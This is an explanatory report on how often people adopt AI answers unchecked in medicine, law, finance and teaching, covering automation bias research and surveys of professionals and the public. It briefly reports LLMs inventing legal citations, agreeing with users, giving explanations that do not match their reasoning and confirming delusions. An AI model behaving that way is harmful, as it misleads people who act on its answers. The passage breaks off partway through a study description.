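# Delegating decisions to AI in health, law, finance and education: how often answers go unchecked, and what that does to shared judgement and norms

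## What counts as delegating a decision to an AI system

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them questions they might once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer, a financial adviser or a colleague. Much of this amounts to looking something up, but some answers go more or less straight into a decision that matters, such as whether to see a doctor, what to file in court, where to put a pension or what mark to give a pupil. A wrong answer can then do harm before anyone notices it. If many people act on answers from a few similar systems, their decisions may also become more alike, even when the answers are good.

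### The definition and its three conditions

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) say a person delegates to AI when a system's recommendation, interpretation or framing goes into a consequential decision and at least one of three things is true: the person did little to verify it independently, compared it with few alternatives, or thought the matter through less than they otherwise would have. Asking for background information alone does not count, but adopting the system's framing can. For example, a tenant who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a landlord might reject its advice to settle but accept its account of what the quarrel is about without considering others.

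Verifying an answer means checking it against a source or judgement that does not depend on the same system. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine can verify the answer by reading the leaflet in the box, but not by asking the chatbot whether it is sure. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Checking that an answer is true is separate from comparing it with alternatives, because a true answer may be only one of several options. A patient may confirm that a drug treats their condition and never learn that physiotherapy does too.

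Reduced deliberation is the hardest condition to establish. It closely resembles what Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and slower reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of generative AI and mathematics learning, contrasts surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a calculator a narrow subtask such as arithmetic but still handles the problem's structure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) places the start of surrender at the point where the output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it. But "reduced" implies a baseline, and only a comparison group can supply one, because nobody can observe how long a particular teacher would have thought about a particular essay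 without the AI.

Because the definition uses "or", meeting one of its conditions is enough. On a strict reading, a doctor who checks a suggested dose in a reference book but considers no other drug has delegated the decision. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno set no threshold for "limited" and no test for "consequential", so two honest researchers could study the same users and report very different rates of delegation.

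*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses "delegation" in another sense, to mean assigning a task to an AI agent or a person, together with the authority and responsibility to carry it out. An example is an agent that trades shares on its owner's behalf. Here, the word means that a person still makes the decision, at least formally, but leaves the judgement behind it to the machine. Two of the task characteristics the paper lists are useful in both senses: how much effort it takes to verify the result, and whether anyone can undo it.

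### Four cases

Suppose a man with a week-old cough asks an LLM whether it can wait until after his holiday. The model lists some warning signs and answers that it probably can. If he goes through the signs, looks at a public health service's page on coughs and rings a nurse line about the one sign he is unsure of before flying, he has consulted the model. If he reads "probably", closes the app and flies, he has delegated the decision to it. The advice is the same in both cases, and so is the outcome if the cough is harmless.

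A lawyer who asks an AI system for precedents to support a motion may treat the reply as a list of leads and read each case in a legal database, or she may paste the citations straight into the brief. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) cites a court filing in which lawyers unknowingly included six LLM-generated citations to cases that did not exist. A lawyer who does this may have thought hard about the argument and weighed several versions of it, but she did not verify the citations, which takes little effort when the question is whether a case exists.

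A saver cannot look up the right way to divide a retirement fund between shares and bonds, because several answers are defensible and the best one will not be known for decades. Consulting an AI system therefore involves comparing options, where in the lawyer's case it involved verifying the answer. The saver asks for allocations at different levels of risk, compares them with the pension provider's default and perhaps an adviser's view, and picks one for reasons he could explain. If he takes an 80/20 split because the model suggested it, he has delegated the decision.

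A teacher with thirty essays and a marking scheme can mark each essay first, then look at the model's mark and reread wherever the two differ. She can also look at the model's mark first, skim the essay, find nothing that seems wrong, and sign. Either way, a human has approved the mark. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that in high-volume settings, supervision can shrink to quick endorsement of whatever the machine has proposed, and that a person needs time, information and some incentive to contest it. Mistakes here also affect the pupil, who, unlike the saver, never chose to rely on the system.

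### Delegation, overreliance and trust

In these cases, the person delegates the decision whether or not the AI is wrong, which distinguishes delegation from overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues use "overreliance" to mean accepting an incorrect output or handing over a decision inappropriately. The man with the harmless cough delegated and came to no harm. Whether he also over-relied depends on how reliable the system is on coughs and how harmful it would be to miss a serious illness. Checking takes time, and skipping it may be sensible when the decision is reversible and the system handles the subject well.

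Trust also differs from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, whereas reliance is something a person does. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Someone may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or accept an answer they doubt at the end of a long shift. A survey in which people report distrusting AI advice therefore does not show that they check it.

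### Automation bias

Automation bias, which predates chatbots, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because an automated aid doesn't flag it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls missing such a problem an omission error. A commission error is following a wrong directive, either despite other available information or without checking the directive against it.

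In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates worked through simulated flight tasks, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. She told the students with the aid that it was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. On six events where the aid gave no alert, they missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong directive that the instruments contradicted, and they followed it 3.92 times on average. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overall, they still did better than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, so the aid introduced new errors but reduced the total.

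A study of prescribing is a closer parallel to the cases above. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous item on the medication list. They told the students to check every alert against a drug reference built into the system. Without computer alerts, the students missed the dangerous item in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous item and flagged a safe drug instead, the students missed the dangerous item 78% of the time (omission) and dropped the safe drug 64% of the time (commission).

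Using an LLM can lead to errors of both commission and omission. A lawyer who files a case the model invented commits an error of commission. A teacher who overlooks a plagiarised paragraph because the model's comments did not mention it commits an error of omission, which is harder to notice afterwards because there is no bad advice to point to. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no direct test of this in the studies it covered. The European Commission's *Article 14* text on human oversight, part of the EU's AI Act, names automation bias as a tendency that overseers of high-risk systems should stay aware of.

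Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that calling an error "over-reliance" presumes its cause, although people using computer support can go wrong for different reasons. As a result, the usual remedies of more training or a changed procedure miss some of those reasons. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some people look at all the information needed to catch a mistake and still make it. A rule requiring these people to check would achieve little.

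### From misuse to aversion and appreciation

Researchers have found that people sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed work on automation and named three kinds of failure, using terms that are still current. Misuse is overreliance, which can take the form of poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of too many false alarms. Abuse is the automation of a function by designers and managers without regard to how it affects human performance.

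Disuse became the better-known problem in psychology after Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* reports five studies in which people chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Several involved predicting how well business students would do. The model outperformed the human in every study. Of the participants who watched both make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. The model's errors put them off, but the human's larger errors mostly did not.

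Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who had not watched an algorithm fail tended instead to rely on its advice more than on advice from other people. In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice (163 pounds; the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who starts at 143, hears 163 and ends at 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.45 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. People who make forecasts for a living relied on algorithmic advice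 less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the control groups of the 2015 studies, who had seen no forecasts, also chose the algorithm more often than the human. The aversion in those studies was a reaction to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. This matters for LLMs because forecasters in those studies learned the true answer after every trial, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about a cough or a contract usually does not.

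Later reviews suggest that aversion to AI is small on average and depends on context. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from two decades of experiments and found mild aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which shrank towards zero in the most recent years. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only where they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. Medical diagnosis was among the areas where people resisted it. Many people still type their symptoms into a chatbot, but those experiments compared AI with a human, and someone with symptoms late on a Sunday night may have no human to ask.

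### How a researcher could measure it

Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of delegation, since a person who already held the same view also agrees. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore propose measuring how often someone adopts the AI's recommendation when it contradicts their own earlier view, an expert's advice, or an alternative the researcher has given them. Several existing measures take this form. Switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, and weight on advice is how far they move toward it. Both require a first answer, which the man with the cough may not have had, and users like him are the most likely to delegate.

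Their other measures track deliberation: how long a person spends on the options, how many independent searches they make, whether they ask for a second opinion, and whether they are willing to justify the decision in their own words. They predict that repeated exposure to confident AI advice will, in some domains, raise the share of choices that follow the AI and reduce independent searching. The prediction is wrong if deliberation holds steady or increases.

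Each of these measures is ambiguous alone. A fast decision may reflect expertise rather than a failure to check. A weight on advice of 1.0 could come from a careless user or from one who checked the answer and found it right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), an experiment with advice that was almost always wrong, ends with a call to measure verification directly, because its data could not distinguish people who relied less on the AI from people who had turned to other sources.

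Ibrahim and colleagues describe further difficulties that arise in conversation. An LLM may give arguments for both options, or the user may accept its reasons for recommending one and then choose the other. Influence also builds up over many turns, and many questions have no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing drafts from before and after the exchange, recording which sources users click on, and planting errors in controlled studies to see whether reliance falls when the answer is wrong. Planted errors seem the most informative method where a right answer exists, but they can't be used for the saver's question, which has none.

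Asking people takes less effort, but it may miss the behaviour altogether. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, the closed survey questions did not show that students had given up their judgement to the AI. This was evident only in their open-ended answers and in focus groups.

### Is it any different from trusting a doctor?

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that delegating decisions to outside authorities is not new, but they argue that delegating to AI is different. Delegation to a doctor, lawyer or adviser is partial and open to challenge, and the professional is accountable. An LLM may give one answer instead of a range of considered options, its reasoning is opaque, and no professional is liable for the answer.

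Some of these claims are too strong. A lawyer who files a fictitious case is still accountable to the court, and a teacher is still accountable for the mark, so the missing accountability is mainly a problem for patients and savers who use the model without a professional in between. A user can also question a chatbot for as long as they like. But Ibrahim and colleagues note that LLMs tend to produce answers that agree with their users and can produce explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer, so pushing back may change the answer when a good doctor would have held firm.

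People seldom check professionals either. Few patients look up the trials behind a prescription, and a patient who simply takes the tablets would meet all three conditions if the prescriber were a machine. An individual's failure to check therefore does not seem to be a fault peculiar to AI use, and the fair comparison is with an unchecked professional or, for people who cannot afford one, with no advice at all. But examinations, licences and the threat of a lawsuit already provide a check on professionals that patients do not have to carry out themselves. Ten patients who ask the same model may also receive something closer to one judgement than to the ten they would receive from ten doctors.

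### The argument in five links

That last difference is the starting point for a larger claim about society, which runs in five steps:

1. People bring consequential questions to AI systems.
2. They adopt the answers with little checking.
3. The systems give similar answers to similar questions.
4. Their users' decisions therefore become more alike.
5. Social norms, the shared rules that people follow because they believe others follow them and expect it of them, move towards what the systems recommend.

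The links need separate evidence. A survey showing that half of all doctors use an LLM supports the first link but not the second, and a benchmark showing that two models give the same answers doesn't show whether anyone acts on them. The second link is also a matter of degree. Suppose two people guess a stranger's weight at 140 and 180 pounds, see the same advice, and each move 45% of the way toward it, the figure Logg and colleagues measured. Whatever the advice was, the gap between their guesses falls from 40 pounds to 22, though neither has given up their own judgement. If each had asked a different friend, the advice would have differed too, and the gap might not have narrowed.

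Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno relate the outcome to algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike. They say that whether the outcome occurs depends on factors researchers can measure: how concentrated the providers are, how similar and how personalised the outputs are, how varied the prompts are, how many people take the advice, and how closely the advice is tied to action. Varied prompts, culturally diverse models or algorithm aversion could each weaken the effect. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which later models learn from people whom earlier models have influenced.

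They acknowledge that the second link, on which the argument most depends, is uncertain because widespread delegation is not yet established. Most of the studies they cite on health, law, finance and personal support recorded intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and did not observe people relying on an AI answer in a decision that mattered.

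## Surveys of how often professionals and the public use AI and check it

Most surveys about AI ask people whether they use it. Fewer ask whether they use it to make decisions, and only a handful ask what they did with the answer. So there is plenty of evidence that people bring consequential questions to AI systems, but much less on whether they adopt the answers unchecked. Several of the most striking figures on checking come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject.

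### Doctors

Two figures circulate for AI use among American doctors, 81% and 72%, and both come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The association surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 and asked which of 17 listed uses of AI they had incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered that question, 72% picked at least one use, 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered, and 19% picked none.

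The American Medical Association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, but that figure includes those who were unsure. The survey report labels the total "awareness or use". Doctors who don't know which tools their clinic has should hardly be counted as users, so 72% is the better figure. It is also fairer to compare with the 38% recorded in 2023, when the questionnaire had no "unsure" option. Use has still nearly doubled, although some of the rise may come from a longer list of uses and from the inclusion of partly completed questionnaires, which the association left out in earlier years.

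The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Another 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12%. Assistive diagnosis does not necessarily involve the most delegation. A doctor who prescribes based on an AI summary she has not checked delegates more than one who runs a scan through a diagnostic aid and then reads the scan herself.

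The association did not ask how often doctors check AI output, and it gives no response rate. It did ask about loss of skill, which affects whether doctors will be able to check in future. On a five-point scale, 70% chose one of the top two levels of concern about today's students and residents, but only 28% did so about themselves. Trainees may well be at greater risk, but the same gap would appear if doctors found dependence easier to notice in other people.

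Doctors also often don't know when their patients have used AI, so they can't correct the advice it gave. While 30% of doctors believe that most of their patients are probably using AI, only 8% say that most of their patients tell them so, and 29% have never had a patient mention it.

### Judges and lawyers

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026) emailed a questionnaire to 502 US federal judges, chosen at random from the 1,738 then serving below the Supreme Court, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They used tools built for lawyers more often than general chatbots.

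The survey asked the judges what they used AI for, and 110 answered. The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Five judges (4.5%) ticked "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) ticked "make decisions". Judges could tick as many options as they liked, so the figures do not show that AI was the main basis for anyone's rulings, and "make decisions" might cover anything from a judgment to the timing of a hearing.

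These small numbers could also understate AI's influence. A judge who relies only on an AI tool to identify the precedents that govern a case has let it frame the decision, but would probably tick only "legal research". Judges also don't see much of the work done with AI. Nearly 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and several did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases cited in the AI version were fake. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit their staff from using AI, a third permit it, and a quarter have no official policy.

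Estimates of the share of practising lawyers using AI in 2026 run from 62% to 94%. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports 62%, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its 83% on more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) measures frequent use instead, finding that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, reports 94%.

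Of these figures, the Texas one seems the best guide to ordinary practice, because the State Bar is a professional body with no AI product to promote and had surveyed its members before. Among Texas lawyers who use AI, 53% use it for legal research and 63% use ChatGPT, about twice the share who use the most popular tool built for lawyers. Of the Texas lawyers who choose not to use AI, 59% cite ethical concerns.

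LexisNexis sells legal research tools, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that 81% of lawyers feel more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources. Just over half of the lawyers worried about becoming too reliant on AI, and 10% said they already depended on it to do their jobs. Concern about inaccurate or invented content has risen from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83%, even as use has spread. These results don't measure how often lawyers check AI output, though worry might prompt them to do so. One in-house legal leader told LexisNexis that reviewing an AI draft can take as long as writing it, which gives a busy lawyer a reason to skip the review.

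A survey by the recruitment firm Paragon, reported by Legal Cheek, comes closer to measuring checking. It found that 67% of more than 250 legal professionals had at some point had to override or correct AI output. Most of them must therefore have examined an AI answer at least once, but the figure does not show how often they checked or how many errors they missed. The other third may have received good answers, not checked them, or not used AI. The survey also found that 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. That answer may not predict what they would do, since the lawyers who filed six invented citations might have given it too.

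### Financial firms and their customers

Financial firms can delegate decisions on a larger scale than any single professional, because one system may handle thousands of customers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial services regulator, published their fourth survey of firms on 26 October 2026. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024, although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), mostly to support decisions that people make and execute.

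Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's account of the results, reports that only 2% of firms deploy AI agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% use or plan to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or make payments.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% had fully autonomous decision-making. The newer 2% figure is a share of firms rather than use cases, so the match between the two is not evidence that autonomy stayed the same.

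A loan officer who approves every application an AI agent recommends would appear in these figures as a human decision-maker. The published results do not show how often staff reject a recommendation or how long they spend on one.

The regulator's consumer research is more revealing because it includes a question about what people did next. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the polling company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026, using an online panel with quotas to match the population. Only 16% used AI for any personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. Of these, 72% used it to summarise, explain or simplify information, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software.

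Yonder then asked the 630 people who had used AI while shopping for or using a financial product what they did as a result. Between 62% and 80% compared the AI's advice with information from a provider or another source, depending on the product. Between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion, and 2% to 6% ignored it. For investments, 78% compared the advice and 18% followed it.

People could give more than one answer, so the number who followed the advice unchecked can't be calculated from these figures. For credit cards, 62% of users compared the advice and 25% followed it. The share who followed it without comparing could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 25%, though neither extreme is likely. Comparison can also be shallow, since a glance at one bank's website would count.

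Even the 16% depends on the question. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* quotes a finding by Lloyds Banking Group, a large UK bank, that 56% of adults had used AI for financial advice over twelve months. Yonder asked about current use for particular tasks, which should produce a lower number than a question covering a whole year. That may explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

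The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports on a smaller sample of 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering them in July 2026. Of these, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, while 86% understood the need to check the sources an AI cites. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample held both views.

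### Teachers and students

In education, the strongest surveys measure use. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers in spring 2025 and found that 60% had used an AI tool for their work during that school year, and 32% did so at least weekly. These figures include both teachers who ask for a spelling quiz and teachers who have a model mark pupils' essays. A teacher who takes a lesson plan from a chatbot will find out in class whether it works and can change it the next day, but a mark goes on a pupil's record, and the pupil may have no way to find out how the teacher arrived at it.

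The UK's Higher Education Policy Institute published a survey of 1,041 full-time undergraduates in February 2025. It found that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. The more common uses included having concepts explained and articles summarised, but 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work. The 18% figure is closer to a measure of delegation than the 88%, but some of those students may have checked the text carefully before pasting it in, and students who submitted only their own words may have taken the whole argument from a chatbot. Both surveys are more than a year old and probably understate present use. Closed questions can also miss students who hand over their judgement, as they did in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*.

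### The public

Pollsters have come closest to asking the public about decisions in their surveys on health. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026. About a third (32%) had asked an AI tool for health information or advice in the past year, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. Most of them wanted general information, but 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care.

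KFF also asked whether people had consulted a professional after using AI. Of those who used it for physical health, 58% had seen a doctor or other provider afterwards, and of those who used it for mental health, 42% had seen a mental health professional. Younger people were less likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without seeing a doctor afterwards, which is more than half of the users in that age group.

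These figures do not measure how often people check the chatbot's answers. Someone with a question about vitamins does not need a doctor, and someone who books an appointment because the chatbot told them to is following its advice rather than checking it. People who did not see a doctor may also have checked the answer elsewhere, such as with a pharmacist or on a hospital's website.

*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a more direct measure. Gallup and the health organisation West Health surveyed more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025. Of those who had recently used AI for health, 14% said that in the past 30 days they had not gone to a provider they otherwise would have seen because of information or advice from AI (question wording from West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare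 information*). This is the clearest survey evidence of people acting on AI advice in an important decision, though it relies on their own account of what they would otherwise have done.

Gallup estimates that the 14% represents 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. It reports that 25% of adults have used AI for health at least once, and 14% of that group would be 3.5% of adults, or roughly nine million people. The percentage is therefore safer to use than the 14 million estimate.

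Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and 34% distrusted it. Some people evidently act on advice they do not much trust, which fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. Most users treat AI as a supplement to medical care. According to Raynes and Maese, 59% of recent users had researched a problem with AI before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. An October Pew Research Center survey, reported by PBS, found that about two in ten US adults get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while about 85% get it from health care providers.

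A larger KFF poll (2026), of 2,480 adults in May, found that 29% now use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Among respondents who get health information from social media, only 36% regularly followed up with a doctor and 35% with another online source, but these figures don't measure how often people check a chatbot's answers.

The broadest evidence on checking across all subjects comes from a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. It covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These are shares of people, so the 66% could include someone who skipped the check on one trivial email. The 56% figure is more informative because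 people tend not to volunteer their mistakes.

F-Secure surveyed 1,500 AI users in April 2026 and found that 70% check AI answers only sometimes, rarely or never. The company sells online security products, so it has a commercial interest in people feeling exposed online. The 70% also includes people with very different habits. Someone who checks every answer about medicine or money but no others would truthfully answer "sometimes".

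### The fields side by side

The table separates questions about use from those about decisions and checking. The percentages have different denominators, so a higher number in one row does not mean that people in that field delegate more.

| Field | Who answered | What the question measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, professionals | 1,342 US physicians, early 2026 (American Medical Association) | Use | 72% have at least one use; 17% use AI for assistive diagnosis |
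| Health, public | 1,343 US adults, early 2026 (KFF) | Use, and use for a decision | 32% used AI for health; 16% to help decide whether to seek care |
| Health, public | 2,407 US adults, late 2025 (West Health-Gallup) | Acting on advice | 14% skipped a visit because of it |
| Law, judges | 112 US federal judges, December 2025 (Jaitley and colleagues) | Use, and use for decisions | 61.6% used AI; 4.5% to inform decisions, 1.8% to make them |
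| Law, practitioners | Texas attorneys, 2026 (State Bar of Texas) | Use | 62% |
| Law, practitioners | Over 250 legal professionals (Paragon, in Legal Cheek) | Correcting AI output | 67% have done so |
| Finance, firms | 105 UK firms, 2026 (The Legal 500) | Deployment of agents | 80%, mostly to support human decisions |
| Finance, public | 630 UK users of AI for financial products, April 2026 (FCA) | Checking and acting on advice | 62–80% compared it with other sources; 14–25% followed it |
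| Education, teachers | 2,232 US teachers, spring 2025 (Gallup and Walton) | Use | 60% |
| Education, students | 1,041 UK undergraduates, published 2025 (Higher Education Policy Institute) | Use in assessed work | 88%; 18% included AI-generated text |
| All subjects, at work | Employees in 47 countries, published 2025 (Melbourne and KPMG) | Checking | 66% have relied on output without evaluating it |
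| All subjects | 1,500 AI users, April 2026 (F-Secure) | Checking | 70% check sometimes, rarely or never |

Most consumers in the FCA survey compared the AI's advice with something else, while most AI users in F-Secure's survey seldom or only sometimes check. These findings could both be true, because the FCA survey was about a particular product, often one that people shop around for anyway, and F-Secure's was about a habit. People may well check more when their own money is at stake. If so, general surveys of checking overstate how often people delegate the decisions that matter most, but no survey here covered both trivial and serious questions with the same people.

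### What people's own reports can miss

The surveys of doctors and lawyers can't show how often they delegate decisions to AI, because a high rate of use is compatible with almost any rate of delegation. If 72% of doctors use AI and all of them check every output against a textbook, none is delegating decisions to it. If only 17% use it for diagnosis but half of those accept whatever it suggests, about one doctor in twelve is delegating diagnoses.

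People also do not reliably report their own use of AI, let alone how often they check it. Of the federal judges, 38.4% said they never used any of the listed tools, but when asked next what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work. Jaitley and colleagues traced the difference to fifteen judges who gave this second answer after reporting that they used an AI tool, three of them weekly. They suggest that these judges may have overlooked something or thought their use too slight to mention. Another judge reported using no AI but had a spouse who used it and passed on the research findings.

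People sometimes use AI without noticing because they did not ask for it. Search engines now place AI-generated summaries above their results, and in KFF's March poll, eight in ten adults said they come across AI-generated content at least several times a week even when they are not looking for it. Someone who acts on such a summary may truthfully report that they have never consulted a chatbot. Unchecked answers are probably even harder to recall, because people who accept an answer within seconds have little to remember.

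In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI chatbot. The share was 69% among those who used AI for health at least monthly and 51% among everyone else. Experience may have taught frequent users what to look for, or people who were already confident may have become frequent users. KFF did not test whether either group could tell true information from false, so these figures don't measure skill at catching errors.

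Professionals have a further reason to answer cautiously. A lawyer who admits to filing unchecked citations admits to a breach of duty, and a doctor who admits to signing unread notes does much the same. Even in anonymous surveys, people tend to describe themselves as they ought to be, so professionals probably skip the check more often than they report.

Low response rates add a different kind of uncertainty. LawNext, a legal technology site, gives the margin of error in the judges' survey as about nine percentage points either way. That margin covers random sampling error and assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not. The 61.6% who reported using AI were 69 judges, and 390 of those sampled never answered. The true share in the sample could range from 14%, if none of the 390 uses AI, to 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much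 the result depends on who replied. Bankruptcy judges answered at nearly three times the rate of appeals judges, of whom only six took part.

The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Enthusiasts may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about AI, which would inflate the figures, while judges who use it quietly may prefer not to say so. Online panels such as the FCA's also probably over-represent people who are comfortable with digital tools. Quotas for age, region and internet ability reduce this imbalance but may not remove it.

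### Who has no affordable person to ask

Surveys are better at showing why people turn to AI. In KFF's March poll, 65% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they wanted quick or immediate information. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, these shares were 29% and 38%. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost.

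Gallup found a steeper divide. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Users also faced obstacles other than cost, as 16% of all recent users had been unable to reach a provider and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by one in the past.

Income makes much less difference to overall use. In KFF's May poll, about three in ten adults across income and education groups used AI for health at least monthly. But the number of users doesn't show who can check the answers. A well-paid patient and a poor one may ask a chatbot the same question equally often, but the well-paid patient can take the answer to a doctor, while the poor one may have to act on it without doing so.

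Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice (30% against 14%), but the two groups used it for physical health advice at similar rates. KFF notes that uninsured adults tend to be younger, and younger people use AI more for mental health whether or not they are insured, so lack of insurance may not explain the whole gap.

In finance, people use AI most for decisions on which they might otherwise pay for guidance. Among consumers the FCA surveyed, about a third of those dealing with pensions or investments had used it, as had nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice. Cost may be one reason. Embarrassment may be another, since 31% of AI users agreed that more AI in money management would spare them from discussing financial difficulties with another person.

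There is less evidence on people who cannot afford a lawyer. In the LexisNexis survey, 77% of legal professionals said that AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law, and one law-firm leader reported a large increase in litigation as claimants used AI to bring claims, some without merit. Lawyers are not neutral about a tool that lets people manage without them, and they are more likely to hear about claims that go wrong than about a tenant who used a chatbot to write a letter and got her deposit back.

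People without access to a professional may still be better off with an unchecked answer than with none. But they are the least able to find out when it is wrong, and often have the least money to recover from the mistake. They may also expect protection that does not exist. Only 40% of consumers in the FCA's survey knew they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. Among those already using AI for their finances, 41% believed they could complain to the firm, go to the financial ombudsman, or both.

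## What conversation logs, court filings and incident reports show

Records of real use, such as chat logs of what people typed and court filings that lawyers signed, don't depend on memory or honesty as survey answers do. But a chat log usually stops before the user makes a decision, and court files and medical reports tend to begin only after something has gone wrong.

### A week of conversations with Claude

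*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study aimed to measure "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion:

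- Reality distortion, where the user could come away with false beliefs. A severe case is one in which the model confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
- Value judgement distortion, where the user asks the model to rule on what is right or who is at fault.
- Action distortion, where the user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the model, for example by asking it to script a break-up message and sending the script unchanged.

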